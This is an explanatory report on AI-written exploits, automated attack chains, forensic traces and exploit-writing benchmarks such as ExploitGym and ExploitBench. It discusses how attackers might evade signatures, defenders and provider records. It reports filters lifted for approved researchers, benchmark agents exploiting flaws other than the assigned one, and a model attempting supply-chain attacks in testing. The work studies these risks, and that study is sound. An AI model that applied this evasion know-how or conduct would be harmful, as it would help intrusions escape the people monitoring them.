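# AI-Written Exploits and Automated Attack Chains, and the Traces They Leave

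## Exploits, attack chains and the traces an intrusion leaves

An AI-written exploit is attack code written by an AI model instead of a human programmer. An automated attack chain is an intrusion in which software carries out the stages, from picking a target to taking the data, and AI models make some or all of the choices. People worry that such attacks could run without human involvement and that they could leave investigators no usable traces. These are separate claims, and much of the public evidence bears on only one of them.

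### Flaws, exploits and fixes

Suppose a lock sold to a hundred thousand households has a design mistake that lets anyone open it by lifting the handle while turning a butter knife in the keyhole. The mistake is the vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The butter knife and the knack of using it are the exploit, which is code or input that makes use of a vulnerability. The replacement part that the manufacturer sends to every customer is the patch. If burglars were already using butter knives before the manufacturer knew about the flaw or had a part to send, the flaw was a zero-day.

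A software patch protects only the systems on which it is installed. It also shows where the weakness was, because anyone can compare the new code with the old and see what changed. After vendors patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). Most of them did not work, and AI had probably written many of them. An attacker with a working exploit can use a program to try it on thousands of systems in an afternoon.

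Definitions of vulnerability, exploit and zero-day vary slightly between sources. The official US glossary entry, NIST's *vulnerability*, includes weak procedures and internal controls as well as faulty systems, so a help desk's practice of resetting passwords for any confident caller would count. Brooklyn College's student glossary, *Information Security*, describes an exploit as a tool, such as a piece of software. Whether a vulnerability is a zero-day usually depends on when the fix was released. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, counts any vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was public, including flaws the vendor knew about but had not yet fixed.

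Exploits are also only one way to break in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that they were the entry point in 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Deceptive phone calls accounted for 11%, an earlier break-in for 10% and email phishing for 6%. Attackers who have a working password don't need an exploit to get in, and most of the attack still has to be carried out after entry, however good the exploit.

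### The stages of an attack chain

The attack chain is the whole series of stages from finding a target to reaching the attacker's goal. Defenders mostly borrow their vocabulary for it from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It sorts behaviour by purpose into fifteen groups:

- Reconnaissance: the attacker gathers information for planning.
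- Resource development: the attacker assembles what the operation will need.
- Initial access: the attacker gets into the victim's network.
- Execution: the attacker gets malicious code to run there.
- Persistence: the attacker secures the foothold, the first working access inside the network, so as not to lose it.
- Privilege escalation: the attacker gains higher permissions.
- Stealth: the attacker tries to pass for normal activity.
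- Defense impairment: the attacker damages security tools so that defenders cannot see, or cannot trust, what is happening.
- Credential access: the attacker steals account names and passwords.
- Discovery: the attacker learns what the network contains.
- Lateral movement: the attacker goes from one part of the network to others.
- Collection: the attacker gathers the data that serve the goal.
- Command and control: the attacker communicates with the machines already taken over.
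- Exfiltration: the attacker carries the data out.
- Impact: the attacker manipulates, interrupts or destroys systems and data.

Real intrusions skip some of these, repeat others and seldom keep to the order. A thief may skip impact, for example, and a saboteur may skip exfiltration. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes an April 2026 revision that split the "Defense Evasion" group into stealth and defense impairment. The split is useful here because the two affect traces differently. An intruder who blends in leaves the records whole and relies on nobody picking out the right lines. Breaking the recording equipment destroys evidence, but defenders can notice when a sensor goes quiet.

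An attack chain is harder to complete than any single stage in it. If an attacker has to get through fifteen stages and has a 90% chance of success at each, the chance of completing the chain is about 21% (0.9¹⁵). Allowing one retry at each stage, with the same odds, raises the chance per stage to 99% and the chance for the whole chain to about 86%. The numbers are made up and real stages are not independent, but the example suggests why noticing a failure and trying again can matter more than brilliance at any single stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributed the limits of autonomous attacks to failures of this sort. AI systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and could not recover from simple errors without help.

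### Three levels of automation

At the lowest level, a person asks a model for one exploit, reads the code and decides what to do with it. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a legal paper about civilians who join in cyber operations, includes a scenario in which a volunteer chooses the target, drafts the code with a model's help and personally launches the attack. It treats this scenario as legally familiar because the causal chain from human act to damage is short.

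At the next level up, an agent, which is an AI model connected to tools, runs several stages under human direction. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with a bare model, which takes one prompt and returns one response. An agent works in a loop, in which it observes the current state, takes an action, and uses the result to choose the next one. This loop is the retrying in the arithmetic above. A person still sets the course and approves the important steps, which may be very few. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an AI developer's account of an intrusion in which models did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in only at critical decision points. That is nearly full automation by volume of work, but the intrusion still belongs at this level because people approved the critical steps.

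At the highest level of automation, a toolchain, the set of programs that carries out an attack chain, runs from target to theft without anyone approving the steps. The legal paper describes a version in which a human sets a goal and withdraws, and the system then makes the operative decisions. The safety report found no reported case outside the laboratory as of February 2026. In November, Google reported one, which Otto describes as having no human in the loop at any stage.

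*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) uses a finer scale with six levels, adapted from the ones engineers use for self-driving cars. They range from no tools at all to a system that handles every security task in all conditions. This scale measures breadth as well as independence. A toolchain that can break into only one kind of badly maintained website, but does so all night without supervision, would rank well below the top level, even though nobody approved each step of its attacks. Claims about "autonomous hacking" often shift between these meanings. The word "agent" is also ambiguous. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and found it applied to anything from a single model with a tool to a team of models with planners and critics.

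Even when a toolchain runs unattended, somebody built or downloaded it, gave it a goal, and arranged for the machines it runs on.

### Where traces arise

A trace is any record an attack leaves, and there are four places to look for one.

An investigation usually begins with the victim's machines, which may hold altered files, logs of who signed in and what ran, and sometimes the intruder's own programs. How much evidence survives depends heavily on the machine. Routers and similar network devices have little storage and cannot run ordinary security tools, so an intruder who stays on one may leave very few traces, as Kutscher notes.

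The network keeps its own records of which computer connected to which, and when. Lin (2016) points out in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that these records are bulky and mostly irrelevant, but they can exist even when no traces remain on the victim's machine.

AI has most changed the traces left on the attacker's own servers. An agent needs some memory of what it has tried, and many designs keep a running record of this outside the model. Anyone who obtains the record can more or less follow the operation step by step. Researchers at Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, read one attacker's session logs and configuration files after the agent accidentally exposed the server it was running on.

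Finally, the companies that supplied the attacker may hold records. A model provider may have the requests and answers, a hosting company the rental account, and a payment firm the payer's details. An attacker can avoid the model provider by using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own machines. The attacker then holds any record of the model's work, but the other suppliers may still have theirs.

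A hypothetical case from Lin shows how the places connect. Someone attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The victim's machine holds a record of the internet address of a computer in Arkansas, which belongs to Karen, who is eighty-four. If subpoenaed, her internet provider can identify her from that address, unless it has already deleted the relevant log or shares one address among many customers. Karen's computer contains malware that keeps contacting an address in Greece, where George is sitting at the keyboard. Each step depends on a different party having kept a record and being willing, or legally required, to hand it over. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, government investigators then consider such evidence alongside what they know of an attacker's habits and motives.

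### Three meanings of "without traces"

The phrase can mean that nobody notices the attack. Lin points out that errant behaviour that leaves no clues prompts no investigation, apart from routine inspections. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before detection, and 122 days in espionage cases. In 52% of investigations, the victim organisation found the first evidence itself. These figures necessarily leave out intrusions that nobody ever found.

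Late discovery can also mean that nobody can reconstruct what happened. One family of malware in Mandiant's cases went undetected for nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days. By the time the victims discovered the intrusion, their records of the break-in were long gone, so they could not tell how the intruder had got in or how far the intrusion reached.

Or it can mean that nobody can say who did it. Working this out is called attribution, and Lin separates three answers: the machine, the perpetrator whose conduct set the intrusion in motion, and the party ultimately responsible. In his story, George is a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group, and the head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence who complained about the San Francisco facility. Finding George's computer identifies the machine but not the party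 ultimately responsible. In an automated attack there may be no one at a keyboard, though whoever configured the toolchain still fits Lin's description of the perpetrator. Attribution often fails even when detection succeeds. *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (The Record, 2026) reports that Google could directly attribute the exploitation of 42 of the 90 zero-days it tracked that year. Attackers, for their part, can never be sure they have stayed hidden.

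These meanings can easily diverge. Suppose a furniture maker with sixty employees runs its web shop on software it has not patched since spring. One Friday night, an attacker's toolchain finds the shop, breaks in through an old flaw and copies the customer list, finishing before morning. The attack is clumsy and leaves eleven thousand failed requests in the server's log. Nobody at the firm reads the log, which is automatically deleted after ninety days. In the fifth month after the intrusion, a hosting company finds the customer list while clearing out a server whose renter has stopped paying, and calls the firm.

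This attack was conspicuous, but it went unnoticed for almost five months because nobody was monitoring for it. It can't be reconstructed either, because the log is gone and the firm can't tell which flaw let the intruder in or whether anything else was taken. But the hosting company knows whose card paid for the server, so the police soon have a suspect. With an alarm that went off at one in the morning and logs kept for two years, the firm would have noticed the attack at once and could have reconstructed the whole night. But if the card had been stolen, the firm might never have learned who was behind the attack.

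### What each kind of evidence can observe

No single source of evidence covers all three levels of automation and all three meanings. Controlled tests provide the cleanest evidence, but they reveal almost nothing about traces. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on single hacking tasks and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice or testing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the single tasks test skills in isolation, and that the ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would trigger an alert. A model can therefore complete a range through activity that any monitored company would detect. Code analysis has nearly the opposite limitation. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company had identified a zero-day exploit it believes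 an attacker developed with AI, but authorship of the code does not establish how much of an attack would have run unattended.

| Kind of evidence | What it can observe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of single tasks | Whether a model can write a working exploit, and how often | The other stages of the chain; whether a defender would notice |
| Whole attacks on cyber ranges | How far an agent gets along a chain without help | Defended networks; the cost of setting off alarms |
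| AI companies' own records | What an account asked of the company's models and what they returned | Rival and open-weight models; often, what happened at the victim's end |
| Investigated intrusions and attackers' servers | What happened in a real network; sometimes the agent's own session logs | Intrusions that nobody noticed; records that no longer exist |
| Intrusions by AI agents under test | An agent's actions against real systems, with the tester's logs to compare | The choices of an attacker with a victim in mind |
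| Analysis of code and behaviour | Signs that AI wrote a program or ran an attack | How much a person edited or steered; usually, who that person was |
| Counts of exploited flaws | How many known flaws attackers used, and how soon | Whether AI played any part; flaws whose use nobody has discovered |

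## Why automation might spread attacks and hide them: the argument

The argument that automation will lead to many more attacks rests on four premises: code has become cheap to produce, software can retry after an error, one operator can run many attacks at once, and attackers need less skill than they used to. The argument that those attacks will be untraceable rests on four others: newly written code matches nothing defenders have on file, it shows no personal style, the model that writes it can run on the attacker's own machines, and the attacker needs fewer accomplices. People often make the two arguments together, although the second partly conflicts with the first.

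### Who expects what

The argument that automation might spread attacks comes most often from national cyber agencies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the GCHQ spy agency, forecast in May 2025 that AI would almost certainly make intrusions more frequent and more intense, mostly by improving methods that attackers already used. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which contains the forecast, also rated fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved. NCSC ties such terms to likelihood ranges, and "unlikely" means a higher likelihood than "remote chance", which it used elsewhere in the document. The forecast therefore did not rule out the attack without human involvement that Google reported in November 2026, and that attack counts against the forecast only if it was "advanced".

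Warnings became more urgent during 2026. In June the Five Eyes cyber agencies of Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). The agencies also expected AI to lower barriers for attackers and make attacks faster and more complex, The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported. More than 100 signatories then warned in an open letter of a "limited window" for preparing defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. The signatories included OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell this kind of AI.

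Some of these forecasts are too vague to test. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), for example, rates it highly likely that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency while their goals stay much the same. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) reports a prediction from the agency's November 2026 review that events could refute. NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that NCSC also expects attackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale.

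Much of the doubt comes from people who broadly accept the warnings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* could not establish whether AI had increased the overall number or severity of attacks, because a rise in recorded attacks may only mean that defenders detect more of them. It judged AI's contribution to the growth in data theft and ransomware to be limited and probably secondary to other causes. In April 2026 Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence work, said that mass-scale attacks run by agents were not yet commonly seen, though she expected them "very, very soon" (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*).

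NCSC's incident figures give little reason to doubt this argument. According to Constantin, NCSC's incident team received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026, and most of the successful attacks still relied on known flaws, stolen credentials or deceiving people. An automated toolchain would probably use these methods too, so the figures are evidence against AI inventing new kinds of attack but don't show much about who or what carried out the familiar ones.

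### Cheap code, many targets, little skill

Cheap code matters only if writing code was a large part of the cost of an attack. Suppose an intrusion costs $10,000 in labour, of which $1,000 goes on writing the exploit. A model that writes the exploit for free saves the attacker a tenth of the total. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) looks for bottlenecks, the phases that hold an attack back, using Mandiant's records of real intrusions and experts' estimates of what each phase cost in past cases. On this view, the same improvement in a model can matter a great deal at one stage and hardly at all at another.

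AI may save intruders more work by giving advice than by writing code. Joyce told Mitchell that intruders used to stop for days or weeks to research their next step or find someone to help, and that some now ask a model during the operation. Establishing how much any of this matters would require comparing the labour in each phase of similar intrusions with and without AI. A fall in the price of exploits wouldn't be enough evidence on its own.

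The premise about scale concerns targets that attackers used to leave alone. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), an academic position paper, argues that agents make it worthwhile to attack the "long tail" of niche and custom-built systems, which once required too much manual effort. Suppose a thief could earn $800 by attacking a dental practice with a home-made booking system. A skilled intruder who needs two days for the job, and values that time at $2,000, would go elsewhere. If an agent can make the attempt for $20 of computing and succeeds one time in ten, each attempt brings in $80 on average, for a profit of $60, and there are many dental practices to try.

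However, attackers have run simple programs against thousands of systems for years without AI, and breaking in is only part of the business. Somebody still has to negotiate the ransom or find a buyer for the data, and that work may not scale so easily. Evidence of one operator entering many small, dissimilar systems by different routes would support the argument, because an agent could adapt to each system. Many victims of one identical exploit would show only the kind of scale that ordinary programs already achieve by repeating the same attack everywhere.

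Underground markets already sell packaged AI tools and AI-generated ransomware to people who lack the skill to build them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The NCSC expected such tools to help novices "from a low base", mainly with opportunistic information gathering and disruption. It thought that only highly capable states would get the full benefit in advanced operations, at least in the near term. In its 2026 review, the agency called AI a "force multiplier", which implies that AI helps already capable attackers most.

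So lower skill requirements could produce many more minor attackers without making any of them formidable. The safety report's experts found it unclear whether AI had enabled substantial attacks that the attackers lacked the skill to carry out themselves, though they thought some people would not have attacked at all without it. It would help to run a randomised trial that gives novices the same practice network, provides a model to half of them, and compares how far each group gets. In a real case, investigators would need to know what the suspect could do before having the model, and they rarely will.

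### Retries and the arithmetic of long chains

The case for retries uses the same multiplication as the earlier fifteen-stage example. If an attack has *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, the whole chain succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. This assumes the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the probability of success at another.

One simulated corporate attack used by AISI has 32 steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 19% of the time (0.95³²). Raising the reliability of each step to 99% raises the chain's success rate to 72%. That four-point gain would look minor on a test of single tasks, but it nearly quadruples the chance of completing the attack.

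If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the 32-step chain succeeds about 0.08% of the time (0.8³²), or one run in 1,260. If the agent can try each step up to three times, it fails a step only when all three tries fail, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Each step then succeeds 99.2% of the time, and the whole chain about 77% of the time (0.992³²). The model is no better at the individual task, and the retries add only about eight actions on average to a complete run.

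The argument from retries is the most persuasive part of the case for automation, but it also depends most on the assumption that attempts are independent. If the 80% figure means that the agent can always do four-fifths of the steps and can never do the rest, retrying doesn't help, because each new attempt fails at the same step. An agent that has lost track of what it has done also may not know that it should retry.

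Assuming that steps succeed independently can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success. Suppose half of all networks are easy and half are hard, and the agent completes each step 99% of the time in the easy ones and 91% in the hard ones. The average is still 95%, but the agent completes the whole chain in 72% of the easy networks and 5% of the hard ones, or about 39% overall, twice the figure for uniform networks. Attackers who don't care whom they rob can target the easy half. Recording how often a second try succeeds after the first fails, for the same step in the same network, would test the retry premise. If second tries succeed about as often as first tries, retries work roughly as calculated.

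### What persistence costs in exposure

Defenders might also notice each attempt. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being noticed, the chance that defenders notice at least one of *n* actions is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 3% for 32 actions and about 63% for 1,000.

The two calculations fit together. Suppose an agent repeats each of the 32 steps until it works, again with independent tries and the same 0.1% chance per action:

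| Chance that one try succeeds | Average actions needed for 32 steps | Chance that defenders notice at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 32 | 3% |
| 80% | 40 | 4% |
| 20% | 160 | 15% |
| 3.2% | 1,000 | 63% |

A few retries therefore add little risk of detection, but many retries add a lot. An agent that succeeds at most steps on the first or second try loses little stealth. An agent that tries everything will probably complete the attack chain if nobody stops it, but it will probably also have set off an alarm.

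Published tests suggest that this conflict is real for current agents. In *StealthBench*, Dawson and Wood (2026) found that no model both solved its task and avoided giving itself away in more than 54% of runs. However, the judges were AI models that read a full record of each run, and a real security team sees much less. The agents were also not asked to be stealthy, so the result reflects their default behaviour. Results from *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks, are consistent with those from *StealthBench*. When the networks had defences, agents ran into decoys and left warning signals.

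Better models would ease the conflict by wasting fewer actions. In the table, most of the gain comes from improving a poor agent. Raising the success rate per try from 3.2% to 20% cuts the chance of exposure from 63% to 15%, while raising it from 80% to 99% barely changes that chance. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long human experts take, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Two newer models then beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and one of them finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. If the steps are independent, that means a success rate of about 98.4% per step, including retries.

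Even a flawless agent has to take the actions a theft requires, such as reaching the customer list it wants to steal. If a well-monitored network gives each action a 1% chance of discovery, 32 faultless actions have about a 28% chance of exposing the intruder. Better models ease the conflict when most alarms come from failed or needless actions, but help much less when the alarms come from the theft itself. Testing successive models in the same defended network, with the monitoring held constant, would show which source accounts for more of the alarms. AISI's ranges can't show this because they have no active defenders.

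The real chance of discovery also varies across a thousand actions. In an unmonitored network it is close to zero however long the agent keeps making mistakes, which is why clumsiness did not hurt the furniture maker's attacker that night. Exposure matters in a quick theft only if somebody acts on it in time, and defenders who notice an alarm at nine in the morning may be several hours late.

But more intrusions make the whole operation more likely to be discovered. One hundred intrusions of 32 actions each make 3,200 actions. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being noticed, there is about a 96% chance that at least one victim notices something. If the operator used the same servers throughout, evidence from that victim may lead investigators to the other 99.

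### The case for tracelessness

Security software has traditionally relied on signatures, stored patterns that identify known malicious files. Code newly written by a model matches no stored pattern, and a model can write a different version for every victim. This threatens signature matching much more than the rest of a defence, because the program must still act on the victim's machine, and defenders can watch for behaviour such as an accounts clerk's computer copying an entire database at night. Human programmers have also long written new malware for particular victims.

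The most literal version of the idea is malware that requests new code from a model while running. As of February 2026 this remained experimental, and the AI provider could cut the malware off by suspending the account. Packing a model inside the malware would avoid that, but the models were too large, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Testing the premise requires a controlled comparison in which AI-written and human-written programs with the same function face the same defences, including ones that examine behaviour. If defences that examine behaviour detect both kinds of program equally often, then new code mainly helps malware evade defences that don't.

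Investigators sometimes connect attacks through a programmer's habits, so a thousand attackers using one model might all appear to share an author. But models also differ in recognisable ways. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) distinguished 15 models with about 90% accuracy by combining the model names that attacking agents supplied with the way the agents behaved. Agents told to hide their identity still left useful evidence in their behaviour. Identifying the model still leaves a very long list of suspects. The deciding test would be whether analysts can sort intrusions by operator when several known operators all use the same model. If they can, the operators' choices of target, timing and infrastructure still distinguish them when a model writes the code.

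When attackers run a model privately, investigators lose the AI company's records, which are perhaps the best evidence. NCSC expected most groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models, so this is an option for ordinary criminals as well as states. The victim and the attacker's other suppliers may still have records. A private model that is weaker than the commercial ones will also need more tries, with the consequences shown in the table above. Measuring how much the missing records matter would require counting how many investigated AI-run attacks involved a private model, and in how many of those the lack of provider records left a question that could not be resolved with other evidence.

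An attacker with fewer accomplices has fewer people who might talk, quarrel over money or get arrested for something else. This argument is plausible, and better signature databases would not help with the problem it describes.

But a criminal who no longer needs a programmer may still need someone to launder the money or buy the data, and those people can also talk to investigators. Solved cases could show how much replacing the programmer with a model would hinder investigations. It would remove an important source of leads if investigators usually reached the culprit through a technically skilled accomplice, but it would change little if they usually followed payments or rented servers.

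## Tests of whether models can write working exploits

The premise that attack code is cheap to produce is the easiest part of the argument for automation to test in a laboratory. Researchers give a model a program with a known flaw, limit its time or budget, and check whether the exploit it writes works. The best models now succeed on a large share of real flaws. That share depends on what the researchers give the model at the start, what they count as success, and whether they leave the program's defences on.

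### How such a test works

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. It uses 898 flaws from real software: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system). For each flaw, the agent gets the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, but not the patch, which would point to the cause. The agent then has two hours and one attempt to break into an isolated copy of the program.

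The scoring is mostly automatic. Each copy holds a flag, a secret string that the agent can read only by running code it has no permission to run, so an agent that submits the right string has broken in. A separate AI judge then reads the record of the run to check that the agent used the assigned flaw and not an easier one. On 58 runs that two of the researchers had assessed, one judge matched the human verdict every time and another matched it 56 times. In the other two runs, the second judge gave credit for an exploit of the wrong flaw. That judge alone assessed the runs of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, so their scores could be slightly too high.

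In the main runs, the researchers turned off the software's standard defences, and OpenAI and Anthropic lifted their safeguards under programmes for approved security researchers. The main scores therefore show what a model can do for someone who has got past the safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 120 working exploits without the company's usual filters and none with them. In 88% of cases, the filters stopped it before it took any action. The filter test used the researchers' standard instructions, and a real attacker might disguise the request.

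### Finding a flaw, triggering it and gaining control

People often confuse three skills when they compare scores: finding a flaw, triggering it, and using it to gain control. With the badly designed lock from earlier, these are noticing that something is wrong with the lock, making it jam, and opening the door. In software, triggering a flaw usually means supplying an input that crashes the program. Gaining control means making the program run code of the attacker's choosing, which many flaws that cause crashes never allow.

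Models can be much better at triggering a flaw than at using it to gain control. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past flaws, tests triggering. The agent reads a description of a flaw and has to produce an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the patched one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74% on it, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On ExploitGym, where the agent has to gain control, the same model succeeded with 15 of 898 flaws, or less than 2%.

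Partial credit can hide this gap. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests agents on 41 flaws in V8 and awards points for each stage they reach between a crash and full control. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used it to test Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the model a score of 32%. But Kimi K3 gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

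None of these three benchmarks directly measures how well models find flaws, because the agent starts with information about the flaw. ExploitGym produced some indirect evidence. Mythos Preview captured the flag 226 times but used the assigned flaw in only 157 of those runs, and GPT-5.5 captured it 210 times but used the assigned flaw in only 120. In the other runs, the agent got in through a different flaw. It usually came across that flaw while studying the assigned one, but occasionally it decided the assigned flaw was useless and looked for another. The models may have remembered some of these flaws from their training. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked or whether the model remembered it, and would find the two models about equally useful, although the official scores put Mythos Preview well ahead.

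### Scores from 2024 to late 2026

In the experiments of 2024, researchers gave an agent the public description of a flaw that the vendor had already disclosed and recorded whether the agent's attack worked. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) points out that such studies did not separately measure whether the agent understood the flaw and whether it could build the exploit. According to AISI, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks in spring 2024, and none completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks and completed an attack on a simulated company network.

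Newer benchmarks use real flaws, and several are already too easy to separate the leading models. CVE-Bench consists of 40 web applications with known flaws, and seven earlier models scored between 26.7% and 66.7% on it in CAISI's tests. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially solved by Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which stayed difficult slightly longer, the strongest models gained control in about half of the tasks in summer 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 100% by September, as Gooding (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

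The best models still have some room to improve on ExploitGym. In the original runs, published in May 2026, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120, GPT-5.4 solved 54, and no other model solved more than 15. The models differed most on flaws in the Linux kernel, where GPT-5.5 exploited 22, Mythos Preview exploited 12, and no other model exploited more than one.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, to approved customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities within limits that researchers set. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, against 32.1% for its predecessor. In a separate exercise it triggered 1,724 Linux flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier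 general-purpose model, had built 166 exploits with the same research setup.

The score of 48.5% probably understates what GPT-6 Cyber can do. ExploitGym's researchers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the software flaws in the test allow full control. If the true share is 65%, GPT-6 Cyber solved about three-quarters of the solvable tasks (0.485 ÷ 0.65), compared with about 27% for Mythos Preview in May. But if OpenAI allowed more than two hours per task, part of that rise comes from the extra time.

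| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent gets | What counts as success | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications; OpenAI uses 34 | In OpenAI's version, one attempt with no description or source code | A definite gain, such as access to files | 26.7–66.7% for seven earlier models |
| CyberGym | 1,507 past flaws | A description; one attempt | A crash that the patch prevents | 74% for Claude Opus 4.6; near the maximum for Mythos Preview |
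| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8 | A description, with standard defences on | Points for each stage up to full control | 32% for Kimi K3; 100% for GPT-6 Astra |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | Source code, a description and a triggering input; one attempt of two hours in the original runs | Full control through the assigned flaw, with standard defences off | 17.5% for Mythos Preview; 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber |

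### Money, time and defences

An attacker has to pay for failed attempts too. GPT-5.5's successful ExploitGym runs cost about $23 each, but it averaged $34.55 per task over the whole benchmark and succeeded on only 120 of 898 tasks. Each working exploit therefore cost about $260 (898 × $34.55 ÷ 120). The equivalent figure for GPT-5.4 is about $420. Both are much less than a specialist's pay for several days, which supports the premise that exploit code is cheap, at least for software without its usual defences.

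When Wang and colleagues turned those defences back on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of 157, GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120 and GPT-5.4 on three of 54. The other models succeeded on none. GPT-5.5's original bill works out to almost $1,500 for each of its 21 remaining successes, before counting the cost of the repeats.

The researchers tested two models with a six-hour limit. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 15 exploits within half an hour and then made almost no progress, as one would expect if it kept meeting the same obstacles. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. This qualifies the argument from retries, because more time helped only the stronger model. A low score can also mean that a model gave up. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only seven tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and often stopped early because it had judged a flaw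 impossible to exploit.

### Mythos Preview and the trend

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about finding flaws and exploiting them.

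To measure exploitation ability, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the sceptics had used results from an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others had relied on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum. On the existing trend, a leading model would have reached Mythos Preview's April level by about November, so this evidence suggests that defenders would have faced the same problem by now anyway.

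The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI examined, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and a much more expensive search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. No benchmark for finding flaws in source code was hard enough to show whether the increase came from a better model or from more spending.

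Mythos Preview did much worse on curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. It found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl is a demanding test because earlier tools had presumably found the easy flaws, but the result suggests that those tools were already good. The start-up AISLE also says that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it unaided in a large program.

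Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, which seems fair because nobody had compared old and new models on the same code with the same budget. It saw a probable advantage in checking the results. A model that can write an exploit can confirm that a suspected flaw is real, which leaves people with fewer false alarms to work through. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws, which Mozilla rated high severity. The number is impressive, but without the cost of the search, it doesn't show how much better the model is than its predecessors.

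### Removing hacking material from training

OpenAI's filters completely blocked GPT-5.5 in the ExploitGym test, but such filters run on the company's own servers and have no effect on a downloaded open-weight model. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. For its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, Moonshot tried to limit the model's ability to write exploits.

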